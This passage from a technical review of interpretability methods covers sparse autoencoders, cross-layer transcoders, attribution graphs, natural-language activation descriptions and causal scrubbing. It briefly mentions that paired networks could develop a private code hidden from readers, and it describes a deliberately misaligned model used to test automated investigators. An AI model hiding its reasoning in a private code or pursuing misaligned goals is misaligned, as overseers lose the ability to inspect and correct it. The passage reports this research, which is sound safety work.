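| Third only | 2.9 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.295 |

The loss is lower with the third feature alone, although its reconstruction is slightly wrong. Minimising the loss therefore gives a shorter explanation with some error. If the network stored two separate features that happened to be active together, the shorter explanation would also be wrong.

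Some sparse autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. *TopK Language Models* (2025) moves this step into the language model, in all layers except the last two. The sparse activations are then part of the computation, so no separate network has to reconstruct them. The paper reports good performance with a moderate increase in size over otherwise identical dense models.

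### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one place in the model, while a transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer by predicting the layer's output from its input through a few active features. Researchers can then trace how one feature influences another without going through the layer's original neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

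$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of the feed-forward layer. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

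The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder for every feed-forward layer produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't raise the figure.

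To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues copy the original model's attention weights and normalization divisors into the replacement and add the transcoder's error back at every layer and position. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly. Because the added error makes up for whatever the features missed, as the remainder does in Steerling-8B, the match is not evidence that the features are right.

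With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. The researchers draw these as a graph, whose nodes are tokens, active features, errors and output logits. The connection from node $s$ to node $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths between the two. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3 to a feature that promotes "Austin". If a feature for naming capitals adds 2 and an error node subtracts 0.5, the total input is 4.5.

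The full graph can have millions of connections, so software removes the weakest and people group the remaining features by meaning. Simplifying the graph loses part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from errors, and they count removed nodes as errors too. For one prompt, a 236-node graph scored 0.87 and a 27-node graph scored 0.58. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a version of the method to models that process both images and text, and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

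### What the graphs have explained

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph had one path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers tested the longer path in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step.

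Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these accounts cover just a small part of the mechanism. In one failure, a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, produced a graph made up almost entirely of error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

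Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions more systematically. For pairs of features, the predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. They made the same changes in both the original model and the prompt-specific replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for tracing effects across a few layers than across many.

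A simpler graph can also be less faithful to the model. In one example, the original model may have used features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder used first-layer features to represent the repeated Copenhagen features, so the graph did not show this interaction.

### Explaining where a head attends

The graphs also didn't explain attention weights, which they treated as given. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show why the heads attended there, although researchers already knew the induction mechanism in small models. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

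Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap. An attention score depends on the vectors at two positions. If features with vectors $v_i$ and activations $a_i$ describe the reading position, and features with vectors $u_j$ and activations $b_j$ describe the other, the score is

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,v_i W_{QK} u_j^T + \text{terms for errors and constants}$$

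Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers look at the largest terms.

In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads matched features for names in general and features for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. On a multiple-choice question, the heads matched features that mark an option as correct.

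This explains individual scores better than it explains the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at all other positions. To track which heads carried each connection, Kamath and colleagues also had to replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. With this change, the steps through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt that produced it.

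### Descriptions in ordinary language

The most ambitious post-hoc results of 2026 come from a method that describes activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model being explained. The first receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, which has only the model's lower layers, reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction.

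This objective does not require readable text, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise them for moving too far from this starting point. The finished versions explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average would explain 0%.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than the redesigned ones, before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In a separate test with a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators with access to such descriptions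 found the root cause of the misalignment more often than those with other tools.

The descriptions also contain false claims. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. They also edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", and used the difference to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time.

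By Rudin's standard, the method is weak because it explains one opaque network with two more. Its descriptions cover what an activation contains at one layer, so researchers still need interventions to find out whether the model uses that information. The method is most useful for suggesting hypotheses for other tests, as it did with the training data.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends similar care with another post-hoc method, the Jacobian lens, which relates activations inside a model to words in its vocabulary. The reviewer thinks the lens finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into interpretations made after seeing the results.

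### Measures that random networks can pass

Both sides often rely on automated explanation scores, such as the one Bai and Ma used for CRATE's neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Transformers with random weights. The scores and reconstruction errors were similar to those for trained models in many settings, across a wide range of model sizes.

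A plausible reason is that a random network still gives different tokens different vectors. A feature that responds to the word "river" is then easy to describe and predict, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine control, together with measures of how abstract a feature is. Scoring an untrained copy of a redesigned model, such as the Prototype Transformer or CRATE, would likewise show how much of the trained model's score comes from learned structure.

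Better scores don't necessarily mean better explanations of the original model either. In Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors and higher automated scores, but they predicted the direction of an intervention's effects slightly less accurately and the size clearly less accurately. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalization divisors cause the errors in size.

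The connections in a circuit are easy to count, but pruning can also find a small circuit for a nonsense task. Well-chosen examples can mislead human judgement. When Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, they could check their labels against every possible problem. They found that a feature they had thought represented sums ending in 5 responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. Most features concern subjects that can't be checked this completely.

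Another useful control, from Rudin, is to ask for explanations of wrong answers. In her example, highlighting the parts of a photograph that mattered for "Siberian husky" produced almost the same image as highlighting the parts that mattered for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky explanation might have found it convincing.

Interventions are usually stronger evidence, but experimenters have many choices in how to run them. Ameisen and colleagues often change several features at once and use the layer where the effect is largest. The experiment's design guarantees that some effects on features before that layer agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. A part can also look unimportant when it is removed if another part compensates, which Kamath and colleagues suspect happens with attention heads. According to Guide Labs,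 Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that random versions of sparse autoencoders matched trained ones even on a test that edits the model's activations. Interventions therefore need a random control too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's stricter count of interpretable weights required each weight's average score on new text to be reliably above a baseline for weights without an interpretation.

### Stricter tests of an explanation

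Causal scrubbing tests whether an activation carries only the information that an explanation assigns to it. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain value in a Python model depends only on whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a string with a double mark, but take this value from another text that also opened with a double mark.
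2. Replace every activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant with its value from a randomly chosen text.
3. Measure how well the model still predicts the closing mark.

If the value also encodes the string's length and the model needs it, the first step will disrupt the prediction. Replacing activations with fixed averages could miss this, because it doesn't test whether two values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. One possible score is the share of the model's improvement over guessing that remains after the alteration. If the loss is 0.69 for guessing, 0.10 for the intact model and 0.16 for the altered model, the share is 0.53/0.59, or about 90%.

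A second approach deletes random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and two parts outside it add 4 and −4. Deleting both parts leaves the lead at 1, so the circuit seems complete. Deleting only the first changes the lead to −3, so the model answers wrongly. A random subset would reveal this problem about a quarter of the time, but it would be found directly by an adversary, which is a procedure that searches for the most damaging subset.

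If the adversary could choose a new subset for every text, it could exploit small random effects and break even a correct circuit. One solution is to make it choose a single subset for a whole batch of texts. Both approaches can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. A failure could then mean that the explanation is flawed or that the model handles unfamiliar activations badly, and researchers have to work out which.

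### Comparing the two approaches directly

Researchers could apply these tests to both a redesigned model and an ordinary model with post-hoc tools, but few have compared the two directly, and apparently none have done so at equal total computation. The closest comparisons have mixed results. Prototypes received slightly higher clarity ratings than sparse-autoencoder features from an ordinary Transformer, while sparse autoencoders on small GPT-2 models outscored CRATE's neurons on short passages. Both comparisons depend on language models' descriptions of features. In the chess experiments behind MoE-X, which used a more objective standard, a wide model did better than a narrower one with a sparse autoencoder, but the experiments matched total size rather than computation.

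The outcome could depend on the choice of computing budget. OpenAI's weight-sparse models need at least 100 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. With 100 units of computation, a developer could train a sparse model about as capable as a dense model trained with one unit, or use 50 units to train a dense model and 50 on tools to analyse it. The sparse model might be much easier to understand but would be much less capable, so the comparison would have to report both ease of understanding and capability.

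Asking investigators to find a planted flaw would be a more practical test than asking them to rate features. Researchers could train redesigned and standard Transformers on the same faulty data, give investigators equal time and computation, and count how often they identify the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already ran a test like this with a misaligned model, but compared only tools for ordinary Transformers. TopK language models would be a convenient first case, because a sparse autoencoder trained on an otherwise identical dense model can use the same rule for keeping the largest activations.
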